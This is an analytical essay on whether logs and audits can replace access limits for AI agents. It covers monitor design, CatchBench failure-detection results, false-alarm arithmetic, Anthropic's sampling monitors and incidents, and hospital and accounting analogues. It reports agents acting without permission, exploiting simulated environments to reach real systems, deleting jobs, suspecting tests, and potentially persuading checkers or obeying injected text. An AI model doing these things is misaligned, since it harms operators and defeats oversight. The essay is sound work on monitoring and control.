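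*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that a monitor that saw only the models' actions did much worse than one that read their reasoning traces or everything. The models, which included the small Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, had a recurrent design and were given questions that contained a cue. In several examples, as the model passed its calculations through more loops, its final answer became shorter and no longer explained the cue's effect, although the researchers had asked for a brief explanation. The trace still showed how the cue had affected the answer. However, the "action" in these examples was a written answer, which gives a monitor much less evidence than a series of database queries, refunds and emails.

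### Why Anthropic hides the reasoning from a checker

A monitor can do worse with a reasoning trace than without one because, unlike a perfect monitor, it may fail to ignore unhelpful content. Anthropic designed one of its monitors around that risk. In the auto mode of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a second model checks risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results its tools return.

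Anthropic removes the agent's messages mainly so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. An agent might write that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. At the retailer, it might write that a manager had already agreed to the $400 refund. If the checker believed this, it would let the refund through. Tool results are a separate danger because injections usually arrive in them. A checker that never reads the customer's message can't be misled by an instruction hidden in it.

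Anthropic also tested the checker with the agent's messages and the tool results added. This version did worse on a set of real cases in which agents had overstepped their instructions. The set had only 52 actions, and Anthropic reports the combined effect of the two additions, so the test doesn't show how much of the decline came from the agent's messages. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The checker needed information about what the user wanted, and the agent's explanation wasn't a good substitute.

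When material is left out, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up or made up the number of an order the user never named. Anthropic accepts this limitation and regards monitoring of traces as a complement to the checker. The checker may catch a rule-breaking action by an agent that conceals its bad reasoning, and the trace may reveal the intent of an agent whose actions look harmless. The retailer could likewise withhold traces from a gate that approves refunds but save them for investigators, who can examine the tool calls first and are under less pressure to decide quickly.

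### Using a trace in an investigation

In tests included in OpenAI's system card, UK AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation and checked whether it stayed within the permitted scope. Astra often asked the user for permission before certain actions, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases, the trace showed that Astra had recognised the messages as automated. That gives an investigator a strong reason to look further and a clue that Astra didn't simply mistake an automatic reply for approval, as an investigator might conclude from the actions alone.

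Traces can also show that an agent suspects it is being tested. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed this in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters to a retailer trying out an agent before giving it broad access, because an agent that behaves well when it recognises a test may not do so with real customers. The tool calls alone might not reveal the agent's suspicion.

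But such remarks don't establish a motive. Astra often considered in its traces that UK AISI's environment might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra overstepped only because it correctly believed that nothing was real, the results are weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real company. UK AISI adds that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models went out of scope after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated. OpenAI similarly cautions that when its monitor judges that awareness of oversight led to a model's behaviour, the judgement is "necessarily not causal", because it rests on an interpretation of what the model wrote.

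An investigator who wants to know what caused the $400 refund can run the case again. OpenAI's simulation does something similar. It keeps the earlier conversation fixed, has the model generate the next turn again, and uses another model to imitate the replies from tools. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% that would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The retailer could remove a suspicious sentence from the customer's message and repeat the case many times. If the overpayments nearly disappear, that is better evidence that the sentence can cause them than a remark in the trace could be. The retailer needs the model's saved input to run this test, and it can keep that input even when the provider withholds the reasoning.

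## Can the records be read accurately and quickly enough?

An investigator who reruns the case of the $400 refund already knows which refund to examine. On an ordinary morning, the retailer has only a log of everything its agent did overnight, most of it harmless. Somebody has to notice that the agent mishandled one complaint. They then have to find the step that caused the problem, which may come well before the refund. For instance, the agent may have opened the wrong order and read the price of a chandelier. They also have to decide whether the agent broke a rule, such as the one requiring a manager's approval for refunds over $100.

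A person or model that does one of these tasks well may do another badly. Nian and colleagues define "audit detection latency" as the time between a violation and its identification as one, so a delay in any of the three tasks adds to it. They treat it as a measure of audit quality, not as a condition for being auditable, so a system could count as auditable under their definition even if its auditors took months to identify a violation.

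Failures are harder to notice in agents than in ordinary software, which often stops with an error message when something breaks. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong or unsafe result.

### Noticing that a run failed

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 methods of auditing agents, from simple rules to large language models. Some methods used only an agent's task and its list of permissions, before a run (one attempt at a task). Others used part of the log, as if the run were still under way, or the complete log afterwards. The test data consisted of 1,187 configurations (each a task or role with its permissions) and 1,162 recorded runs.

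| Evidence | Task | Material | Best score | Score with no skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Find permissions the task doesn't need | 1,187 configurations | F1 of 0.695 | 0.601, from flagging every permission |
| During the run | Predict failure | 376 coding runs (SWE-Gym) | AUC of 0.818 | About 0.5 |
| During the run | Predict failure | 660 customer service runs (tau-bench) | AUC of 0.645 | About 0.5 |
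| After the run | Detect failure | The same coding runs | AUC of 0.850 | About 0.5 |
| After the run | Detect failure | The same customer service runs | AUC of 0.665 | About 0.5 |
| After the run | Name the decisive step | 126 failed runs (Who&When) | 45.2% | 11.9%, from guessing at random |

A detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

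The 0.850 score for coding runs overstates how well that detector performs. The detector is a neural network that starts from random settings, and the 0.850 came from a single start. It averaged 0.774 over twenty starts, while a steadier detector averaged 0.824 over five.

Even the score of 0.824 may depend little on what the agents did. Failed coding runs tended to be shorter than successful ones, and a statistical model given only each run's length also scored 0.824. When Zhao and colleagues added information about how the steps depended on one another, the score changed by −0.005 (95% interval −0.026 to +0.015). A detector that relies mostly on run length would be no use for spotting an email that leaks customer records.

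The customer service runs are closer to the retailer's situation. In them, four models each attempted 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Run length is a weak predictor of failure there, and even the best detector ranked a failed run above a successful one only about two times in three.

Detectors given only part of the log of a customer service run never reached 0.70, the threshold Zhao and colleagues set for a useful warning. On coding runs, some passed it with only the first quarter of the log. But the length of that first quarter reveals the length of the whole run, which nobody knows while an agent is still working, so these results don't show that a live monitor could give a useful warning that early.

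The check before the run looks for permissions that an agent could do without, so it bears directly on broad access. The best method, a language model, found 84% of the unnecessary permissions, but the task needed about four in ten of those it flagged. Some of the test material was too easy. In one of its six sources, the unnecessary permissions always came last in the list, and a rule based only on position found all 510 of them without a mistake.

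### Finding the step that caused it

People had already marked the step they considered decisive in each of the 126 failed runs. Eleven language models read the runs and tried to name that step. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 45.2%, though the next three models were too close for Zhao and colleagues to rank them. The team later tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which scored between 45.2% and 50.0% depending on the attempt. The newer models therefore did only slightly better, if at all.

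These runs were short, averaging about nine steps. The models received only the first 1,500 characters of each step, which truncated about a quarter of the steps and may have caused some of the misses.

A shortlist works better than a single answer. Astra and Opus 5 included the right step in their top three suggestions in 76% to 79% of runs. That would help an engineer at the retailer who already knows that a run went wrong and can check three steps by hand, but it is much less useful to someone who wants an automatic verdict on each incident.

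The answers also vary between attempts. Opus 5 scored 45.2% both times it was tested under the same conditions, but the second time it named a different step in 9 of the 126 runs. If the retailer plans to discipline a supplier or rewrite a tool based on an answer, it should ask the model more than once.

Changing how the models read the log didn't reliably help. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the paper that introduced the 126 runs, found that models located the decisive step better when they read a log one step at a time. But Zhao and colleagues found that reading the whole log at once worked as well or better for seven of ten models. Their two methods also showed the models different amounts of text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading order.

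Specialised tools have had similar trouble. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that searches backwards and forwards through the dependencies between steps. The method found the exact step in 46.0% of runs from the part of the collection that CatchBench uses, and in 29.1% of runs from the other part, which has a different format and typical length. It identified which of several agents was at fault more often, in 68.0% and 73.0% of runs respectively.

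Some of the disagreement may come from the people who marked the steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that these labels are expensive and often ambiguous, and that tracing long runs by hand gives inconsistent results. If the agent misread a price at step 3 and ignored a warning at step 5, two careful engineers might blame different steps.

One way to get failed runs with a known cause is to plant the error. *ReCast* (2026) describes a collection called Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted mistakes into successful runs and kept only the runs that failed as a result. This produced 12,326 failed runs. But planted errors can be detectable as edits. When Zhao and colleagues planted faults in one set of runs, a simple check that did not require understanding the task could find every edit, so they did not count those results as evidence.

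### Deciding whether it broke a rule

Most of these tests concern agents that failed at their tasks, which isn't the same as committing a violation. If an injection in a customer's message leads an agent to send the customer database to a stranger, the run still counts as a success when judged only by whether the agent issued the correct refund. An agent that wrongly turns down a valid refund has failed, but it may have kept within every permission and rule. The 0.665 for customer service is therefore not an estimate of how often a monitor would catch a leak. Leaks might be easier or harder to spot than failed tasks, and the benchmark doesn't measure the difference.

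For some rules, the last task is the easiest of the three. If the log has the necessary fields, a short program can check whether large refunds followed the approval rule, without a language model.

Other rules require judgement. Under "Use customer data only as the complaint requires", a reviewer has to decide whether the agent had a good reason to open a second customer's record. Perhaps the two customers share an address and the lamp went to the wrong one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes a tool called AgentRx that tries to narrow such questions. A model writes conditions that a correct run should meet, the tool checks each step against them, and a second model judges the results. The second model then has less to read, but somebody still has to trust the conditions the first model wrote.

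### Ten harmful calls in a million

About half of the runs in CatchBench's detection tests had failed. Harmful actions should be far rarer in a working business, so a larger share of alerts would be false alarms.

Suppose a large retailer's agents make one million tool calls a day, of which ten are harmful. The retailer's monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, and it misses one harmful call, which nobody reviews. If a person spends five minutes on each alert, the day's alerts take about 834 hours to review, which is full-time work for 104 people.

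The share of alerts that are true is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the share of calls that are harmful, *r* is the share of harmful calls the monitor catches, and *f* is the share of harmless calls it wrongly flags. With *b* = 0.00001, *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, this share is about 0.0009, or one alert in 1,100, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time.

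The reviewers' workload depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, *f*. Raising *r* until the monitor caught all ten harmful calls would only add one real alert to the 10,000. Lowering *f* to 0.01% would cut the total to about 109 alerts a day, which would take about 9 hours to review. One in twelve would then be real, which should be enough to keep a reviewer's attention. For half of the alerts to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 0.0009%.

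The retailer can't judge from an AUC whether a monitor is good enough for this, because an AUC measures how well the monitor ranks calls overall, not its error rate at the threshold where it raises an alert. A buyer should ask how many false alarms a monitor produces on a normal day's log when it is set to catch most of the harmful calls.

The example also treats each alert separately. One odd complaint might set off twenty alerts that a reviewer can clear together, so the real workload could be lower.

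### How Anthropic reviews its own agents

In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic described two language models that review the logs of its staff's AI agents after the agents have acted. The first reads only what an agent writes. It covers all output with reasoning from the most common agent programs, for most internal users, and 5% of such output from other tool-using traffic. The second also reads the agent's input. It covers 25% of the exchanges in which an agent from those common programs takes an action, 0.2% of other tool-using traffic, and everything the first model flags.

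A 25% sample can cover more than a quarter of a run, because each sampled exchange includes the earlier part of the run. If a run has ten exchanges and each is sampled independently, the chance that the monitor sees at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance is about 2%. A harmful action at the end of a run appears in only one exchange, so the chance that the monitor sees it is 25% or 0.2%, unless the first monitor flags it.

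The first monitor flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it read, close to the 1% in the invented example. Anthropic treats a lower figure as better, which suggests that it regards most of these flags as false alarms. Another automatic stage filters out common kinds of false alarm and summarises what remains. Researchers then read about 50 runs a week and escalate any that worry them. People therefore see only a very small, heavily filtered part of the record, so the quality of the system depends mostly on the filters.

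A security blogger's commentary on the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives similar sampling rates and the same roughly 50 reviews a week. It also describes an incident that the monitors couldn't have caught, because the employee's AI use was neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

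Logs can also sit unread for months. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, after an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly left open to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally reviewed only a sample of such test transcripts, after the fact. It began looking for unauthorised access because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, not because of anything found in routine review.

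That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In a later assessment, Anthropic said the search had relied on an AI agent and had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which had been on record for about seven months before anyone recognised it.

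Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read those more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic changed its interpretation of the incidents even though its investigators had the full transcripts both times. In July, it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that the models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. It later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It now says that in July it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on the models' own reasoning.

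People can also misjudge alerts. Before training its models, Anthropic uses automatic monitors to flag faults in training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. The company says flaws had begun to outpace its ability to filter or fix them, and it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Those flags concerned training tasks, not agents' actions, but a reviewer who faces a thousand false alarms for each real one has even more reason to dismiss alerts too readily.

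Since the incidents, Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of agents. For its riskier tests, it has also added a monitor that blocks certain actions before they run, so it no longer relies only on reading the record afterward in those tests.

### If models read everything

People may not need to read the logs themselves, because the retailer could have a model read every tool call, at any hour, and pass on only what matters.

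Automated review does solve the problem of volume. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed, the work would take about 767,000 hours, or some 380 years of full-time work. The retailer could also raise its sample from 25% to 100% if it paid for the extra review.

Reading everything doesn't reduce the error rate, however. The monitor in the example already reads all one million calls and still raises 10,000 false alarms. The retailer could add a second model to check the alerts. If that model clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones, about 108 alerts reach a person each day, of which 8 are real. The review takes about 9 hours instead of 834, but the system misses one more harmful call.

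That calculation assumes that the second model makes different mistakes from the first. If both flag the same harmless scripts, the second will clear far fewer false alarms. Similarly, two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful calls will together miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but close to 10% if they miss the same calls.

The agent and its monitors may also share weaknesses, especially if they run on the same model. According to Anthropic's April update, agents that rarely misbehave can help supervise others, provided that their failures are independent. When Anthropic later tested new after-the-fact monitors on its three main incidents, the monitors missed the most serious one because they accepted the agent's account of its situation.

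Using another company's model may help, but perhaps less than the retailer hopes. In CatchBench's permissions test, two models from different companies supplied many of the labels, and Zhao and colleagues warn that even their agreement may reflect preferences that the models share. An ordinary program that compares each refund with the price of the order has quite different weaknesses from a language model. It would miss a cleverly worded email, but it would flag a $400 refund for a $40 lamp however the agent explained it.

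Delay is also a problem, because even a fast alert has to wait for someone to act on it. Suppose the retailer has the better monitor, which raises 109 alerts a day, and one reviewer who works eight hours every day and clears 96. The backlog grows by 13 alerts a day and reaches 390 after a month. A new alert then waits about four days before the reviewer reads it, and whatever the agent started may still be going on. A second reviewer would clear the backlog, but an alert raised at 02:15 would still wait until the working day starts.

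The retailer could remove that wait by having the monitor revoke the agent's credentials automatically. With 100 false alarms a day, the monitor would then shut down a well-behaved agent about every 14 minutes.

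## Why does logging restrain employees, and does it restrain agents?

Employers don't read most of their staff's log entries either, yet many trust them with broad access. A log can restrain an employee even if nobody opens it, because the employee can't tell which entries somebody will check. Suppose a clerk at the retailer wants to look up an ex-partner's new address. The clerk's role allows the search, but the system would log it under the clerk's name, which may be enough to deter the clerk.

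Deterrence of this kind is one of four ways a log protects an organisation that gives people broad access. A manager who finds a mistake in the log can also show the clerk how to avoid the next one. The log helps the organisation assign responsibility by recording who did what, and it helps people repair the damage where they still can. Only deterrence can prevent a first offence, because the other three begin after someone has found something wrong.

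### When a penalty deters

In the economics of crime, a penalty deters someone when *p* × *F* > *g*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *g* is what the person would gain. Suppose the address is worth $50 to the clerk, and losing the job would cost the clerk $20,000. If the retailer catches one such search in 1,000, the expected penalty is $20, so the search is worth the risk. If it catches one in 100, the expected penalty rises to $200 and the search is no longer worth it.

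So a retailer that misses 99% of improper searches can still deter them if the penalty is severe and the clerk knows about the checks. The University of Wisconsin's *Simple Internal Control Checklist for Small Business Owners* (2025) recommends that owners periodically review payments and supporting documents, partly because would-be fraudsters will know that someone is monitoring transactions.

Real employees probably don't calculate like this. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at one Taiwanese medical centre, found that certainty of punishment had less effect on staff's intention to comply when they felt more closely monitored. More monitoring and more certain punishment may therefore reinforce each other less than an employer would hope. But the survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, and its participants may not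 have been typical even of that centre's staff.

### Emergency access in hospitals

Hospitals have tried something close to the retailer's plan, with people instead of agents. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) explains that hospitals find detailed access rules very hard to write and maintain, so they typically let many more people open a record than need to. Refusing access can also be unusually harmful in a hospital. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian thesis on access to patient records, notes that hospitals usually allow access when in doubt, whereas other safety-critical systems, such as air traffic control, deny it.

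Many hospitals set limits but let staff override them, an arrangement known as "break-the-glass" access. As *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes it, a clinician can override the limits in a true emergency but must justify doing so. The system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it afterwards. Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14 Access control* tells organisations to follow up every such case as a nonconformity, or departure from the normal rules.

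Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. So many staff used the exceptions, and so often, that the word "exception" did not fit. Rostad and Edsberg also concluded that nobody could feasibly audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the reasons staff gave were uninformative or came from a ready-made list.

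Hystad reports figures from Rostad's later doctoral work, which covered eight hospitals over one month. Staff used a general exception, meant for legitimate work that the access rules hadn't anticipated, for 17% of record views. They used the separate emergency route only 67 times. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records. The 17% of views and the half of records are compatible, because staff may open one patient's record many times, and a single exceptional view is enough to include it in that half.

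Requiring employees to give a reason seems to restrain them much less once they have done it many times. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, a third of the most frequent users of the exception did not consciously choose a reason from the list. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on hospital cabinets that dispense drugs automatically, describes a similar problem, with nurses habitually overriding the pharmacist's check when nothing was urgent, sometimes because of queues.

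According to Norway's data protection authority, which Hystad cites, organisations argued that working out what each user needed would take too much effort, and that their logs protected privacy well enough to justify broad access. The retailer would make almost the same argument. But Rikshospitalet's staff looked up records more than a million times in October 2010, and hospitals mostly checked random samples, the records of well-known people, and cases where a patient asked who had looked.

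Software can reduce the number of log entries people have to read. In a pilot in Oslo, software scored about 7.3 million lookups for unusual patterns and gave 150 an especially high score. Heads of clinics followed up 29. Those figures don't show how many improper lookups the software missed. Fabbri and LeFevre instead searched for an innocent explanation for each lookup, such as a known connection between the doctor and the patient. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026), such explanations could account for over 94% of lookups. Even so, a hospital with a million lookups a month might have almost 60,000 left to explain.

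The retailer could use this method with its agent by matching each customer record the agent opens to an unresolved complaint from that customer. It might do better than the hospitals, since it can require a complaint number in every tool call. But an explanation doesn't prove that an access was proper, because an agent handling a genuine complaint could still copy the customer's address somewhere it shouldn't.

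In hospitals, logging can also deter staff from reading information they should read. In one survey that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents said that they had at least once not read such information because their access would be logged. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading it. Some of the retailer's clerks might likewise avoid opening a second customer's record when they need it to resolve a complaint.

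### Warning staff who opened records improperly

The best evidence that following up on a log changes behaviour is *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022), a trial published in *JAMA Network Open*. Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large US academic medical centre flagged 444 medical staff who had opened the records of patients they weren't treating. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night and sent nothing to the other 225. The email said that the centre had identified the access, knew of no work reason for it, and regarded unauthorised access as a privacy violation.

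| | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| Average violations per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

That is a 95% reduction in the share of employees who reoffended. The warning worked even though the centre punished nobody until the trial was over. In the group without warnings, 88 of the 326 repeat violations came within ten days of the employee's first, so a monthly review would have come too late to prevent many of them.

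The monitoring system recorded and flagged both groups, but only one group learned that anyone had noticed. The trial therefore shows that a log combined with a quick response restrained people much better than a log alone, at least once they had broken the rule. It didn't compare logging with no logging, so it can't show how many other employees avoided opening records improperly because they knew about the log.

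The result warrants some caution. The paper's title calls the trial nonrandomized, although Jiang and colleagues write that they selected the warned employees at random. The trial took place at a single centre, and one of the three researchers works at Protenus, a company that sells monitoring of access to patient records. But a modest flaw in the design probably wouldn't explain a difference as large as that between 2% and 40%.

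It is less clear why the email worked. It may have deterred people by raising their estimate of *p*, or it may have corrected a misunderstanding. The centre bans staff from opening the records of relatives, friends and colleagues without written permission, and some staff may not have realised this. Of the repeat violations in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as the first violation, which would fit people following the progress of someone they knew. The difference matters to a retailer with an agent, because correction may work on an agent where deterrence doesn't.

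### When a firm is too small to divide duties

Accountants, like NIST, accept review of records as a substitute where a firm is too small to separate duties. COSO, a US body that publishes a widely used framework for internal control, suggests that managers in such firms regularly review detailed transaction reports. They can also compare selected transactions with the supporting documents, count the stock themselves and check reconciliations, which compare the firm's accounts with records such as bank statements.

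A cashier who can issue refunds can pocket a customer's payment and hide the theft by recording a refund. *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for small local governments from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, suggests controls for offices that can't have different people take payments and issue refunds. It suggests that cashiers document every refund and account for it in the daily reconciliation, and that somebody periodically review the refunds. It also suggests requiring a manager's approval for refunds above a certain amount, which combines review with a limit on what cashiers can do alone.

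Auditors give weight to this kind of review. *CFO* magazine's *PCAOB to Auditors* (2009) describes guidance from the US regulator of company audits, using the example of a finance chief who checks the bank reconciliations that a staff accountant prepares. If the auditor finds the review effective and sees no other signs of risk, she can reduce her direct testing of the reconciliations.

However, the Office of the Washington State Auditor says reviewers must be diligent and thorough, understand the risk they are looking for, and be ready to follow up on irregularities. Even then, the review may only reduce the risk. The handbook also recommends least privilege, and warns against giving employees full access just in case they have to cover for a colleague. Review makes up for a shortage of people, and the handbook doesn't treat it as a reason to loosen permissions.

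Reviewing records also works in small firms because there are few to review. COSO notes that the founder or leader often knows the business well enough to know what to expect in a report. A shop owner who reads 40 refunds a week at a minute each needs 40 minutes and may recognise the customers' names. If an agent issues 4,000 refunds a day, reading each day's refunds at the same pace would take about 67 hours, and nobody would recognise many of the names. A shortage of staff is also a weaker excuse for not dividing duties, because the retailer can run a second agent with different permissions without hiring anyone, although two copies of one model may make the same mistake.

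### Penalties and agents

The inequality *p* × *F* > *g* applies only to someone who would bear the penalty and considers it before acting. The retailer can shut its agent down, but the agent has no wages or reputation to lose, and there is little reason to assume that it fears a shutdown as a clerk fears dismissal. The retailer could write in the agent's instructions that auditors will read the log. This might make the agent more careful, but the effect would come from the instruction rather than from a penalty, and the retailer would have to test whether it works.

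Penalties do affect a model during training, where a version of the inequality applies. Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for finishing a task and deducts 10 points when a reviewer catches it breaking a rule. If the model can finish only by breaking the rule and reviewers catch 5% of violations, the average deduction is 0.5 points, so training would reward breaking the rule. Reviewers would have to catch more than 10% of violations to reverse this. But penalties in training are a kind of correction, because they change the model. A retailer that rents a finished model doesn't control these penalties.

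Even an agent that responded to threats would still make honest mistakes. If it misreads a price and refunds $400 for a $40 lamp, it hasn't chosen to break a rule, so a larger penalty wouldn't have deterred it. In a prompt injection, the outsider who wrote the message is the one who gains. A log could deter that person only if it led investigators to them, and it may lead only to a new email account.

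Logging still deters the retailer's own staff. A clerk who wants an ex-partner's address could ask the agent to find it, but is less likely to if the log records who made the request. If the log shows only the agent's account, giving the agent broad access lets every employee who can instruct it search anonymously. The survey that Surapani and colleagues cite suggests that many employers can't yet trace an agent's actions to a person, so they probably can't rely on this deterrent.

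### Correcting one clerk or every copy

A manager has to correct employees one at a time. The hospital had to warn 219 people separately, and new employees may need the same warning. An agent won't remember yesterday's reprimand unless somebody adds it to its instructions or stored notes, but one change to the shared instructions or to a faulty tool reaches every copy at once. The retailer can also replay the case that went wrong to see whether the change fixed it. A manager can't properly test a clerk this way, because the clerk will remember the complaint and know what the manager wants to see.

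The disadvantage is that every copy also has the same fault. Suppose twenty clerks each issue 50 refunds a day, and one of them misunderstands a rule that affects one refund in 50. That clerk issues one wrong refund a day. If twenty copies of an agent do the same work and misunderstand the rule, they issue twenty wrong refunds a day.

Because the agents repeat the fault twenty times as often as the clerk, an auditor is likely to find it sooner. If the auditor checks a random 5% of refunds and recognises a wrong one on sight, the retailer will issue an average of 20 wrong refunds (1 / 0.05) before the auditor sees one, whether the clerk or the agents are at fault. That takes about 20 days with the clerk and about one with the agents. If the retailer then needs a week to act, the clerk issues 7 more wrong refunds and the agents issue 140. Correcting agents can therefore work better than correcting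 people, but only if the retailer acts quickly.

The fix may also be incomplete. A retailer that rents its model can change the instructions, tools and permissions, but usually not the model's underlying tendencies. Adding a sentence about the returns policy to the instructions may prevent most of the errors but cause a new one elsewhere, so the retailer should rerun the failed case and a sample of cases the agent previously handled correctly.

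Sometimes the retailer should correct the permissions instead. Rostad and Edsberg found that when hospital staff did give informative reasons for an exception, those reasons suggested how the hospital could meet the same need without an exception. They thought that more structured and detailed logs could be very useful for reducing exceptions. The retailer could likewise study a month of its agent's tool calls, find that complaints about broken goods never required a script, and remove that permission. The hospitals justified broad access by the effort of working out what each user needs, and a good log reduces that effort.

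### Who answers for an agent's actions

If a log entry correctly names the clerk who issued a refund, it nearly settles who has to explain the refund. Dekker's thesis, *Flexible Access Control for Dynamic Collaborative Environments*, describes a system based on this kind of accountability. Users in places such as hospitals act without an immediate check, but must later give auditors a justification that a computer can verify. An agent could quickly produce many such justifications, but if one failed, the auditors would need a person who could explain the failure and bear the consequences.

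Responsibility therefore moves to the people and firms behind the agent. If the agent leaks customer records, the retailer will want to know who granted the role, who wrote the instructions, who ignored the alert, and perhaps whether the model's supplier described its weaknesses accurately. Holding them responsible can restore some deterrence, because a manager who expects to answer for an agent's actions has a reason to limit its access. A log of tool calls won't show who set up the agent's access and instructions, so the retailer also has to record who approved each permission and why.

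Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that accountability requires someone who can question and judge an action and demand a correction, and that a log is only evidence in that process. They examined 63 public sources on AI agents, 46 of them research papers, for signs of the mechanisms this process needs. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37 sources, independent checking of results in 4, recovery from wrong actions in 2, and a way to challenge an action in 1.

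These counts show only what people publish about agents, and companies may have controls they don't describe. Shi and DiFranzo also chose sources with unusually detailed descriptions, so the sample isn't representative. Still, the imbalance matches a weakness in relying on logs. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer's refund, the retailer may hold a complete record of the refusal while the customer has no reference number to quote and nobody to appeal to.

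Repair depends least on who caused the harm. The retailer can use a log to reverse a mistaken refund whether a clerk or an agent issued it, as long as the refund is still reversible.

### Agents without private motives

Someone who favours broad access could reply that agents don't need much deterring, because an agent has no ex-partner to look up and no debts to pay. Much employee misconduct does seem to have personal motives. The hospital staff who kept returning to the same patient's record probably had personal reasons, and the Office of the Washington State Auditor tells managers to watch for employees under financial pressure. If the retailer gives the night shift's work to an agent, it may well see less snooping and petty theft.

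An agent with no motive to misuse its access can still make mistakes, and a prompt injection or a dishonest clerk can supply the motive. An agent can also overstep to complete its task. In a case OpenAI disclosed, an agent published data just to have a web address to cite.

The reply also weakens the case for replacing limits with logs. An employer can leave most of an employee's log unread because the employee doesn't know which part someone will read. If an agent needs no deterring, an unread log does little to restrain it, and the retailer has to rely on finding and fixing faults. A 1% chance of detection might stop a clerk from looking up an address, but if the retailer finds only 1% of its agent's harmful actions, the other 99% still happen.

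## When does an audit come too late?

Even when the retailer finds a harmful action, it may be too late to prevent most of the damage. If an alert comes five minutes after the agent starts emailing customer records to a stranger, the retailer can protect only the records the agent hasn't sent yet.

### A jewellery shop and its alarm

In 1999 Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, proposed a way to time this race, which he called Time Based Security. One of his examples is a jewellery shop with a plate glass window. Burglars can break the window instantly, and the alarm goes off within a second. The police then take about two minutes to get the call, check that it is genuine and drive to the shop. That gives the burglars 121 seconds, and the owner needs to know how much they can carry off in that time.

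In Schwartau's formula, the shop is secure if *P* > *D* + *R*, where *P* is how long the protection holds, *D* is how long detection takes, and *R* is how long the reaction takes. A safe that takes ten minutes to cut open would meet this condition, because the police would arrive about eight minutes before the burglars got in. With only the shop window as protection, *P* is zero, and the exposure window is *E* = *D* + *R*.

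Small delays add up. Schwartau gives the example of a company that detects an intruder in ten seconds. It takes two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to reach a computer, and two to fix the problem, so the intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He adds that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

Schwartau advised companies to assume that *P* was zero for their networks, because nobody could measure how long a firewall would withstand a new attack. In an article for *Times Higher Education*, he concluded that companies should speed up detection and reaction and rely less on protection. Someone who favours logs over limits could reasonably cite him, but the retailer has more control over its own agent than over an unknown attacker. The retailer decides what the agent can access and how fast the agent can act,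 so it can often calculate *P* and can also raise it.

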